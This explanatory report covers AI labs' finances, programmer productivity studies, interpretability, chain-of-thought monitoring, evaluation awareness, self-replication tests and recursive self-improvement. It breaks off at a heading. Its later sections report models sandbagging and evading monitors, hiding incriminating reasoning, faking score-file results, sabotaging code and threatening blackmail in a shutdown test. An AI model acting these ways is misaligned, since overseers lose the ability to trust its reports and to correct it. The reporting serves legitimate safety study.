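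A lab with the best model is under pressure to keep improving, because the median stay at the top of the capabilities index kept by the research group Epoch AI is about seven weeks. Customers notice which lab is ahead. In September GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, took about 13% of the corporate AI spending tracked by the payments company Ramp, against about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. Customers can also turn away from the leading labs altogether. Meta, one of Anthropic's biggest customers, has been trying to use less of Claude as it builds its own models. The consulting firm Capgemini found that 59% of executives at large companies planned to make more use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as AI costs exceeded their budgets. An investor at Baillie Gifford, which put about $1.5 billion into Anthropic before the flotation, told reporters that he expects most of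 the value to go to whoever is at the frontier. If investors believe that, a lab that falls a few months behind may find it harder to raise the money to catch up.

Anthropic's flotation showed how much investors would pay on the strength of these hopes. The company sold shares at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and trading began on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026), a report in Fortune, gives a valuation of $1.5 trillion. That includes options and other shares promised to staff; without them the valuation was about $1.1 trillion. News reports on the day said that the sale had raised $81.3 billion, already a record. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy more shares, which raised the final total to $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The founders sold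 shares worth about $2 billion. On the first day of trading, the price jumped to $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price.

Seven other companies bought a further $26.0 billion of shares privately at the same price. They were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC, all of which make chips or sell computing. A supplier that invests in its customer can expect some of the money to come back as orders. This makes sense for each company, since Anthropic needs the computing and the suppliers want the business. But it makes demand for AI look stronger than it would if the labs could spend only what their customers paid them, and it makes the companies more dependent on each other's success. Anthropic warned in its filing that its partners also rely on outside finance, and that they might deliver computing late or not at all if they could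 no longer get it.

Investors were nervous too. In early October, prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion. By November, after a briefing on its finances and a sharp fall in technology shares, some were considering $1.1 trillion. During the same weeks there were worries about the cost of data centres and the sudden exit of Jensen Huang from Nvidia. A listed company faces investors' reactions in public every quarter. Dario Amodei called for a slower pace before the listing, and that will be harder to act on now that shareholders have bought in expecting growth.

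The labs pass some of this pressure on to their customers by cutting prices. OpenAI cut the prices of its cheaper models, said that usage had risen as a result, and told investors that it might cut them again. In the example of the two rivals, if the cost of AI fell from 3 to 1, a one-in-eight chance of success would be enough to justify adoption, so firms that were right to hold back at the old price would now have good reason to buy.

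### What studies of programmers found

Programming offers the best evidence on whether AI pays, because developers adopted it early and their software records every change they make. In early experiments, people finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI. But in a 2025 randomised trial by the research organisation METR, experienced developers working on open-source projects took 19% longer when they used AI. The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because it tested tools from early 2025 and coding agents have improved greatly since. It did show that a tool can help with set exercises and still slow down experts working in a large codebase they know well.

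The study by He and colleagues is much larger and covers more recent tools. It uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which coworkers normally check before it is added. The company aimed to double the number of pull requests per engineer, and by April 2026 the monthly average per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3.

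Some of that increase might have happened anyway. To estimate AI's share, He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. The true effect could be much smaller. The developers were not randomly assigned to use AI, and the early adopters were already unusually productive. Two other methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average effects of roughly 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use, but they are more confident that AI raised output than they are about the size of the increase.

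The developers apparently didn't split their work into smaller pieces, even though a target like this encourages it. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. Output rose by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones, which fits METR's result for mature projects.

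The trouble came in code review, where the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers filled the gap, so some of the company's speed came from having people read less of what the machines wrote. Developers did not have to undo changes more often than before, which is reassuring, though that measure would miss problems that develop slowly.

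The firm was also close to an ideal customer for AI, with many new projects and no limit on what developers could spend on the tools. He and his colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound on what other firms could expect. They did not measure whether the extra code brought in any money.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured output closer to finished products. It studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each person who adopted an AI tool with someone similarly active in the same week a year earlier, so that the comparison group would include few unrecorded AI users. The study covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work unattended. Among developers who had adopted all three, the increase in output was smaller at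 each step towards a product customers could use.

| What developers produced | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A 30% rise in releases is still a large effect. But Demirer and colleagues found that although four big software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, had more new apps, people did not use new apps any more in the first three months after launch than they had before. A larger share of the new apps had hardly any users. The study did not cover software that companies write for themselves, where much of the embedding of AI happens, so it may miss some of the benefit.

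The gain can look small when measured across all programmers rather than just enthusiastic adopters. In *Who Is Using AI to Code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and ran it on over 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States but has raised quarterly output by only 3.6%, with nearly all the benefit going to experienced programmers. A study by He and colleagues, however, found similar gains among engineers at every level of seniority, so it remains unclear who benefits most.

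### What happened to profits

In McKinsey's survey, only 37% of respondents said AI had contributed anything to their organisation's profit before interest and tax, about the same share as a year earlier. Just 6% both attributed at least 5% of that profit to AI and called its value significant, and that share hadn't changed either. Yet 80% said AI had made them personally more productive.

Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect from AI on employment or productivity at their own firms over the past three years. Both surveys rely on what people say rather than on accounts, and McKinsey sells advice on how to use AI, but in both, most firms have yet to see a financial return they can identify.

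The executives in both surveys still expect gains from AI. Those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted that it would raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. That would be useful, but far short of the transformation that the labs' valuations suggest. Past forecasts also give some reason for caution. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said that it had. TechInformed reports that a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis similarly found that early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently match later results in their industries.

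### How faster workers can leave a firm no richer

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to weak links. Writing code is one stage of making software, and people still have to decide what to build, check the code and get the product to customers. If AI speeds up only the writing, work piles up at the next stage, as it did for the reviewers in He and colleagues' study.

The size of this effect depends on how easily AI's output can replace human effort, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. A high value means that plenty of one input makes up for a shortage of the other, and a value near zero means that the two are needed in almost fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. Demirer and colleagues estimate a value of 0.25. In the simplest version of such a model, with one stage and equal weight on AI's output A and human effort H, final output is

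Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If A and H both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling A raises output by 21%. Multiplying A by ten raises it by only 26%, and no further increase in A can push it beyond that, because the human part has become the limit. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the ceiling exists with any weights as long as the elasticity is below 1.

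A firm also doesn't profit from an hour its employee saves unless the employee does something valuable with that hour or the firm pays for fewer hours. Two-thirds of McKinsey's respondents reported little or no AI-related change in total employment, so at most of these firms the saved time has not reduced payroll. Employees may have spent some of it improving their work or doing work that nobody needed.

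At He and colleagues' company, monthly spending on one of the two AI coding tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Output per developer rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level, so the AI cost of each pull request went up more than tenfold. The spending is still small next to an engineer's salary, but about a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

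Competition can then remove whatever gain is left, as it did for the two rivals whose price fell to 95. A survey would find no extra profit at either firm, although both had become cheaper to run. This may explain part of McKinsey's flat 37%. It can't explain why nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that productivity had not changed, because a price war removes the profit from higher productivity but not the productivity itself. Shallow use is a likelier reason for their answer, since people who spend 1.5 hours a week with a tool will not transform a company with it.

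Defenders of rapid adoption reply that the gains are late, and computers are a good precedent. Companies spent heavily on them from the 1970s to the 1990s and for a long time saw little benefit. The spending paid off only where firms also reorganised their work, trained people in new skills and let more of them make decisions. Something similar may be happening with AI. Nearly three-quarters of the firms that reported the biggest gains in McKinsey's survey had fundamentally redesigned how they work, against a quarter of the others. But only 92 respondents were in the group with the biggest gains, and well-run firms may be better both at redesigning work and at making money.

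This reply can excuse disappointing results for a very long time. If profiting from AI depends on experience and reorganisation, the share of firms that do so should rise as more of them scale it up, but it didn't rise between 2025 and 2026. One year is too short to settle the matter, especially as coding agents have only recently become good enough to take over whole tasks. Still, the two groups of companies can't wait equally long for results. An insurer can take ten years to reorganise its claims department around AI and count the effort a success, but Anthropic has to pay for its computing in the meantime.

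## In what sense are AI systems opaque?

Suppose an insurer's AI model refuses a claim and the customer asks why. Engineers at the lab that built the model can inspect every number inside it but may still be unable to explain the refusal. The model can write an explanation, but that explanation may leave out what caused the decision. If the insurer asks the lab what data it used to train the model or how it tested the model on similar claims, the lab may decline to answer.

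People call AI "opaque" for all of these reasons, but they are separate problems. A lab could publish everything it knows and still be unable to explain the refusal.

### Why a trained network is not like written code

People write the rules that ordinary software follows. If a food-delivery app lets customers add a tip, a programmer wrote the code for that option, and another programmer can find it and change it. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) uses this example to contrast ordinary software with language models. Whatever rule a language model follows for refusing claims came out of training and is spread across a great many parameters. Amodei compares training to growing a plant, where a gardener picks the species and puts up a trellis but does not decide where each leaf goes.

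With enough patience, an engineer could list every multiplication that led the model to refuse a claim, but nobody could use that list to predict what the model would do with the next one.

The labs can't reliably predict a new model's abilities either. Pretraining lowers a single score, called loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the lab's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. Below 0.8, models became much better at hacking and mathematics, and he says nobody could have predicted the scores at which these abilities would appear. He expects more new abilities between 0.7 and 0.68. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he admits that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and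 may not be testing for them.

Opacity also makes fears about AI hard to confirm or dismiss. In 2025 Amodei wrote that there was no solid real-world evidence of models deceiving people or seeking power, because researchers had no way to catch them planning it. That left theoretical arguments, which some people found convincing and others laughable, and he sympathised with both reactions.

### How interpretability works

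Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computation. They began by studying single neurons, the small units of a network. This worked fairly well on image models, where one neuron might respond to cars and take input from others that respond to wheels. But in language models, most neurons turned out to respond to a mix of unrelated concepts.

The jumble comes from superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several of them. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts as points on a clock face, at twelve, four and eight o'clock. One neuron records how far right a point lies and the other records how far up. The "up" neuron has the same value at four and at eight, so a researcher who looks only at that neuron can't tell which of those two concepts is active. A researcher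 who looks at both neurons can, provided that few concepts are active at once.

Researchers recover the patterns by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the first network's activity from a long list of candidate patterns, using only a few at a time. Many of the resulting patterns, called features, match recognisable ideas, some as specific as "genres of music that express discontent". Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and used another AI system to label them.

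Researchers then trace how features combine into circuits. When a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, its feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with the feature for "capital" activates one for Austin.

A feature might accompany a decision without influencing it, so the last step is to change the feature and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic once amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

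Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, took this approach further with a tool called the Jacobian lens. A model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer its state is a long list of numbers, h. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, calculated how a small change in h would alter the state at the final layer, for the current token and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

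J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

Multiplying a state by J gives an estimate of the final state it tends to lead to. The model's own output stage then converts that estimate into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the model has become more likely to produce at some point, whether or not it ever does. The averaging matters because a pattern might favour a word in one prompt for reasons specific to that prompt.

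Claude answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens shows it partway through the computation. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language account of the same research, describes how swapping the pattern for France with the one for China changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. When the researchers suppressed these patterns altogether, the model still wrote fluently, but its ability to reason in several steps fell almost to zero.

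These experiments are good evidence that the patterns are part of the model's reasoning, since editing a by-product of it would have changed nothing. But the patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. The lens detects only concepts that fit into a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the model are mostly noise. Most of the evidence also comes from a company studying its own models. However, the company released the code, and Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, has reproduced some of the findings on an open-weight model.

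### What it has not shown

Interpretability has worked better for confirming faults than for ruling them out. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the lens showed the word "manipulation" as the model typed false results into a score file, but the auditors could see the false results anyway. More impressively, the lens showed "fraud" and "secretly" in a model that Anthropic staff had trained to sabotage code, even on ordinary requests where its output looked normal. But the researchers knew what was wrong before they looked. Amodei describes a test in which the investigators knew less beforehand. One team planted a fault in a model, and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

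Nobody has shown that these methods can certify a model as free of hidden faults. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million features would be at most 3% of them. Finding a feature for fraud is a reason to investigate, but failing to find one is weak evidence that the model has none, because so much of it is unmapped.

Amodei hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI. In a 2025 essay, he wrote that he would bet strongly on having it within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. If he is right about both, the scan could come years after the systems for which it is most needed. In November 2026 he was still writing that avoiding loss of control depends partly on how well developers can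 look inside a model.

### Reading what models write

Without a reliable scan, labs read the chain of thought, which is the text a model writes before it answers or acts. A monitor, typically another AI model, checks this text and the actions that follow for signs of misbehaviour. The method works because a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it has to produce the next token, so on a long problem it writes down intermediate results and uses them later. If an agent needs twenty steps to get around a restriction, some of the plan will probably appear in the text.

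Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called chain-of-thought monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. Their many co-authors included Yoshua Bengio and, as Gizmodo later pointed out, Pachocki. They accepted that monitoring would miss some misbehaviour but thought it promising enough for labs to invest in. They also asked developers to consider how their design decisions might affect monitorability.

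Monitoring a model through its chain of thought is fragile because the chain of thought is itself an output shaped by training, and nothing guarantees that it records the computation behind an action. A model may reach a decision without writing it down, or it may write a justification that omits what mattered. If a lab rewarded innocent-looking reasoning, the model might learn to produce it without changing its behaviour.

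OpenAI reported both weaknesses when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The model card, quoted by The Stack, calls the drop in monitorability "substantial".

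OpenAI noted, however, that the results came largely from tests in which people had told the model to hide. It had found no sign of secret reasoning encoded in ordinary-looking text, so it thought the danger might be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It also judged Astra better aligned overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

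That last figure is encouraging but hard to interpret, because flags count only detected misbehaviour and Astra is harder to monitor. Half as many flags could mean half as much misbehaviour, or part of the drop could be misbehaviour that went undetected. OpenAI's evidence favours the first explanation, since Astra evaded monitors mainly when told to, but it doesn't rule out the second.

Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work before it writes anything. Several safety experts were less concerned about Astra than about the precedent, because they expected other companies to copy the technique and extend it until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, told Pachocki that others might go further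 even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard.

Avoiding one architecture would not be enough to keep models readable. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, OpenAI researchers measured how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write. Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved models' ability to reason without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could increase their control over what they write. The researchers call both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability but conclude that models will become harder to monitor as labs scale them up. The causes include ordinary methods of improving models, so a lab can't keep its models readable simply by avoiding mistakes. Pachocki now wants labs to agree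 on limits to further progress until they can monitor their models better.

### What the labs disclose

Some opacity comes from companies choosing not to disclose information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of how much they tell the public about their data, computing, models and customers' use of them. The average was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney got 14 each. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group of seven that averaged 36. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still reported the December 2025 index as the latest edition in October 2026.

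The fall looks worse than it was, because the researchers changed the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. But companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports, compared with 74% a year earlier. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, withheld figures for computing and energy use that it had published in 2024. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

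For a firm deciding whether to buy an AI model, the most serious gap in disclosure may concern test results. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model. A high score means less if the test questions were in the training data.

The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which suggests that companies can practice disclosure and still make money from AI. But Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to fix many of the gaps.

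Competition also discourages openness. When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures in November 2026, he acknowledged that they would show rivals where the company stood. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded with his company's equivalent curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and remarked that labs rarely share such data. The two curves help outsiders follow the pace of AI, but an insurer could not use them to learn anything about its refused claim.

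### What testing can and cannot establish

Buyers who know little about how a lab made its model have to judge it by its behaviour. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) observes that this makes it more important to test a model when a firm installs it and to monitor it afterwards. Faults can be hard to reproduce, because a model's output may change with the wording of a request or with earlier parts of the conversation.

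Testing for rare failures takes many trials. Suppose an insurer runs 3,000 test claims and the model handles every one correctly. A model that fails on one claim in 1,000 would still have about a 5% chance of achieving this result, so the insurer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. At a million uses a day, that allows up to about 1,000 failures daily.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses |
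|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower, even zero. But the calculation assumes the trials are independent and resemble real use. The insurer would learn much less from 3,000 variations on ten claims than from 3,000 different claims.

A model that can distinguish a test from real use may behave differently in each, so test results may not show how it will behave in use. This ability is called evaluation awareness. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. This single result may not hold for newer models, but Pachocki expects awareness to keep growing.

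If a model recognised a random 20.6% of the insurer's tests and behaved perfectly in those, the upper bound would change little, because the other 2,382 trials would still put it at about 0.13%. But recognition probably wouldn't be random. The tests that matter most give a model an opportunity to do something terrible, and these often look staged.

In one Anthropic test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and read that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The model never resorted to blackmail. But the Jacobian lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything, and when researchers switched off the patterns associated with being in a test, it threatened blackmail in some runs. Anthropic concludes that the earlier good behaviour may have depended partly on the model recognising the test. The experiment doesn't prove this, because removing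 those patterns could have disrupted the model in other ways. Still, the original result clearly gave too favourable a picture of what the model might do under slightly different conditions.

### The comparison with medicines and employees

People who favour rapid adoption can answer that society trusts many things whose inner workings it can't see. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Amodei calls the lack of understanding of AI "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", which is hard to reconcile with the history of medicine. Regulators approve a drug because it worked in trials that started with a few volunteers and then expanded, and they keep watching for side effects after it goes on sale. Employers can't see what their staff are thinking, so they check references, start new staff on small tasks, limit what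 each person can spend and audit the accounts.

On this view, a lab should test a model, release it to a few users, watch what happens and then release it more widely. Staged release also partly avoids the problem of evaluation awareness, because the customers' work is real. In some respects a model is easier to study than a person, since a tester can repeat the same situation a thousand times and change one detail each time.

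This argument works well for much of what firms do with AI. An insurer mainly needs to know how often its model misjudges claims and whether customers can get mistakes corrected. It can have experienced staff recheck a sample of claims to measure the error rate, and it can give customers an appeals process. A full account of the model's circuits would add little, except where the law requires firms to give reasons, as it does for some mortgage decisions.

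The comparison with medicines fails partly because of evaluation awareness, which means that an AI model may recognise when it is being tested and behave differently. A drug cannot do this, so its effects in a trial are a fair guide to its effects in ordinary use. Drug companies also sell the same molecule for decades, whereas labs replace their models every few months and need a new track record for each one.

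Employees are a closer match for AI systems because some of them behave better when the boss is watching. Firms survive this because a dishonest clerk works at human speed, fears dismissal or prison, and seldom has the same weakness as everyone else in the office. But copies of a model share the same faults, so if an unusual kind of claim triggers a bad decision in one copy, it will tend to do so in all of them at about the same time.

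Staged release also depends on people noticing failures while they are still small enough to reverse. That is realistic for a model that underpays claims, but much less so for the failures some researchers fear, where a model misbehaves only once it has enough access to do serious damage. In a small, closely watched release, such a model could produce the same clean record as a safe one.

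## What is a self-sustaining AI system, and how close are present ones?

When people warn of AI that could sustain itself, some mean a program that copies itself from one computer to another until nobody can delete it. Others mean AI that builds better AI without human researchers. A third worry is that society might rely on AI for so much of its work that turning it off would do too much harm. People conflate these in public debate, although any one of them could happen without the others. For example, an AI that does excellent research may be unable to escape from its lab, and an insurer can become unable to operate without a model that has never copied itself.

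No present system could keep running for long without people. Data centres need electricity, spare parts and technicians, and thousands of people work in the factories that make the chips. But a system could depend on people and still be out of their control, because it might pay them, trick them or be too useful for them to shut down.

### Copying itself

To survive against its developer's wishes, a model would have to get its weights out of the lab, find a computer powerful enough to run them, pay for it, and keep running there once people started looking for it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests these skills with a set of 86 tasks called RepliBench. When AISI introduced it in 2025, five leading models managed many of the tasks but struggled with identity checks and with keeping a copy running for long. AISI judged that the models posed no credible threat yet but were improving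 rapidly.

Success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI stresses that these skills have improved only in controlled, simplified environments. It thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers. It had also seen no evidence of models trying to replicate unprompted.

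RepliBench tests the steps separately, so a low score is more informative than a high one. A model that fails an essential step probably can't replicate, but AISI does not claim that a model that passes every step could complete the whole sequence. If a model had a 60% chance at each of four independent steps, it would get through all four only about 13% of the time, and with a 90% chance at each, about 66% of the time. The real chance could be higher, because an agent can try again after a failure, or lower, because someone defending a real network might notice the first attempt.

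*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) goes further, concluding from start-to-finish runs of the task that existing systems had already crossed the "red line" of self-replication. A complete run is better evidence that a model can combine the steps than separate tests of each skill are. It still doesn't show that a copy could last on a machine whose owner wanted to remove it, and persistence was one of the things the models AISI tested did badly.

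AISI's published results date from the third quarter of 2025, so they are weak evidence about the much stronger agents of late 2026, some of which have acted outside their limits. The warning about rising skills has held up better than the reassurance about real conditions.

The danger also depends on who holds the weights. The weights of a closed model such as Claude are on servers its lab controls, so making a full copy would require stealing them. An agent could more easily copy the small program that sends requests to the lab, but the lab could disable that copy by closing its account. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer can't recall the copies, though each copy still needs a computer to run on. The best open-weight model may therefore be a better guide to the risk of self-replication than the best model overall.

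### AI that builds its successors

Writers use "recursive self-improvement" for very different things. METR (2026) compared definitions and found that some people, including Musk, count any contribution AI makes to improving AI, which has been happening for years. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve the term for AI that improves AI entirely by itself, which nobody has achieved. METR's researchers prefer to ask about self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and chips stayed the same.

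The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The modern argument relies heavily on the ability to copy AI systems. A lab can't hire a thousand more leading researchers, because they don't exist. Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought Research, quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, thinks that fewer than a hundred people may drive the biggest innovations. Once AI could do their work, a lab could run as many copies as its chips allowed.

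More than 20 researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic's Clark and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, described this possibility in September 2026 in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* A few thousand people now develop frontier models, and the group thought full automation could add the equivalent of millions more, InfoCom reports. Years of progress might then take months. The researchers accepted that limited hardware, diminishing returns or the difficulty of automating everything could prevent this. They still wanted governments to prepare beforehand, because there might be no time once an explosion had begun.

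### Whether the loop speeds up or fades

Better AI can do more research, but the easiest discoveries come first, so each improvement tends to need more research than the last. Economists compare these two effects using r, the number of times software capability doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research, and an AI that is twice as capable gets through twice as much of it in a month. Doubling capability means multiplying the total effort so far by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. The AI doing that work is also twice as fast. The time each doubling takes, compared with the previous one, is therefore

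2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take as follows.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Total for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 | No limit |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | About 110 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | About 41 months |

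With r at 0.5, progress slows after full automation. With r at 2, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into about 41 months. That can't literally happen, so progress would speed up until something outside the formula stopped it. The row for 1.2 shows that an explosion needn't be sudden. Progress also heads for infinity in that case, but the fourth doubling still takes more than eight months.

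The formula leaves out hardware, which takes years to design and build. It also leaves out the time experiments take, since even a faster researcher has to wait for a training run to finish before learning from it. And it applies only if people do none of the work. If they still had to do a tenth of it at their old speed, research could never go more than ten times as fast, however good the AI was. At Anthropic, people reviewing code have already become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder, much as they did at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

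### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put r at about 1. They start from an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year. The labs' research staff and computing for experiments have also each grown about threefold a year, so efficiency has roughly tripled with each tripling of effort.

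That would put AI research on the line between fading and exploding, but nobody knows r well enough to say which side it is on. Other estimates of yearly algorithmic progress range from 1.5 times, for training small models, to 10 times, for the whole process of building a model. With the same growth in effort, they would put r between about 0.4 and 2.1, which covers every row of the table.

AI also doesn't do all the research yet, so Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more research a lab gets done when its model improves, measured in points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. For progress to keep speeding up by itself, those 4.5 points must in turn roughly double the lab's research effort, or increase it by about 15% per point.

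The actual figure seems to have been lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was doubtful. Anthropic's engineers later said Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers were probably exaggerating, so even 9% may be too high. But they also think the effect has been growing, and an average over more than a year would hide a recent jump.

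Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, while Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong. Much of this gap could come from how far one trusts what engineers say about themselves. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers said AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times. If 1.4 replaces 4 in Cunningham and colleagues' formula, the loop would have to be about seven times stronger, which is within Naam's range. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

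### What Anthropic measured

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The index uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work was at AL5.

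Anthropic rated itself, with help from its own models, using internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged that having AI judge AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method. The reported rise is so steep that some of it must be real, but another lab could get a very different number using the same scale.

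The share of work that AI leads also doesn't show how much it speeds up research. If the 26% that Claude led had taken no time, and the rest had taken as long as before, Anthropic's research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain must come from the other 74%, where people work with AI's help.

Estimates of that help vary widely. In July, a METR researcher started from Anthropic's statement that its engineers were merging about eight times as much code as before. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, the overall gain in a simple economic model is 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. Under other assumptions, METR got a range of roughly 2.3 to 2.9. But AI may write longer code for the same job, so the amount of code may overstate the work done. By October, Anthropic staff answering informal polls said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, though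 METR considered those answers very weak evidence.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

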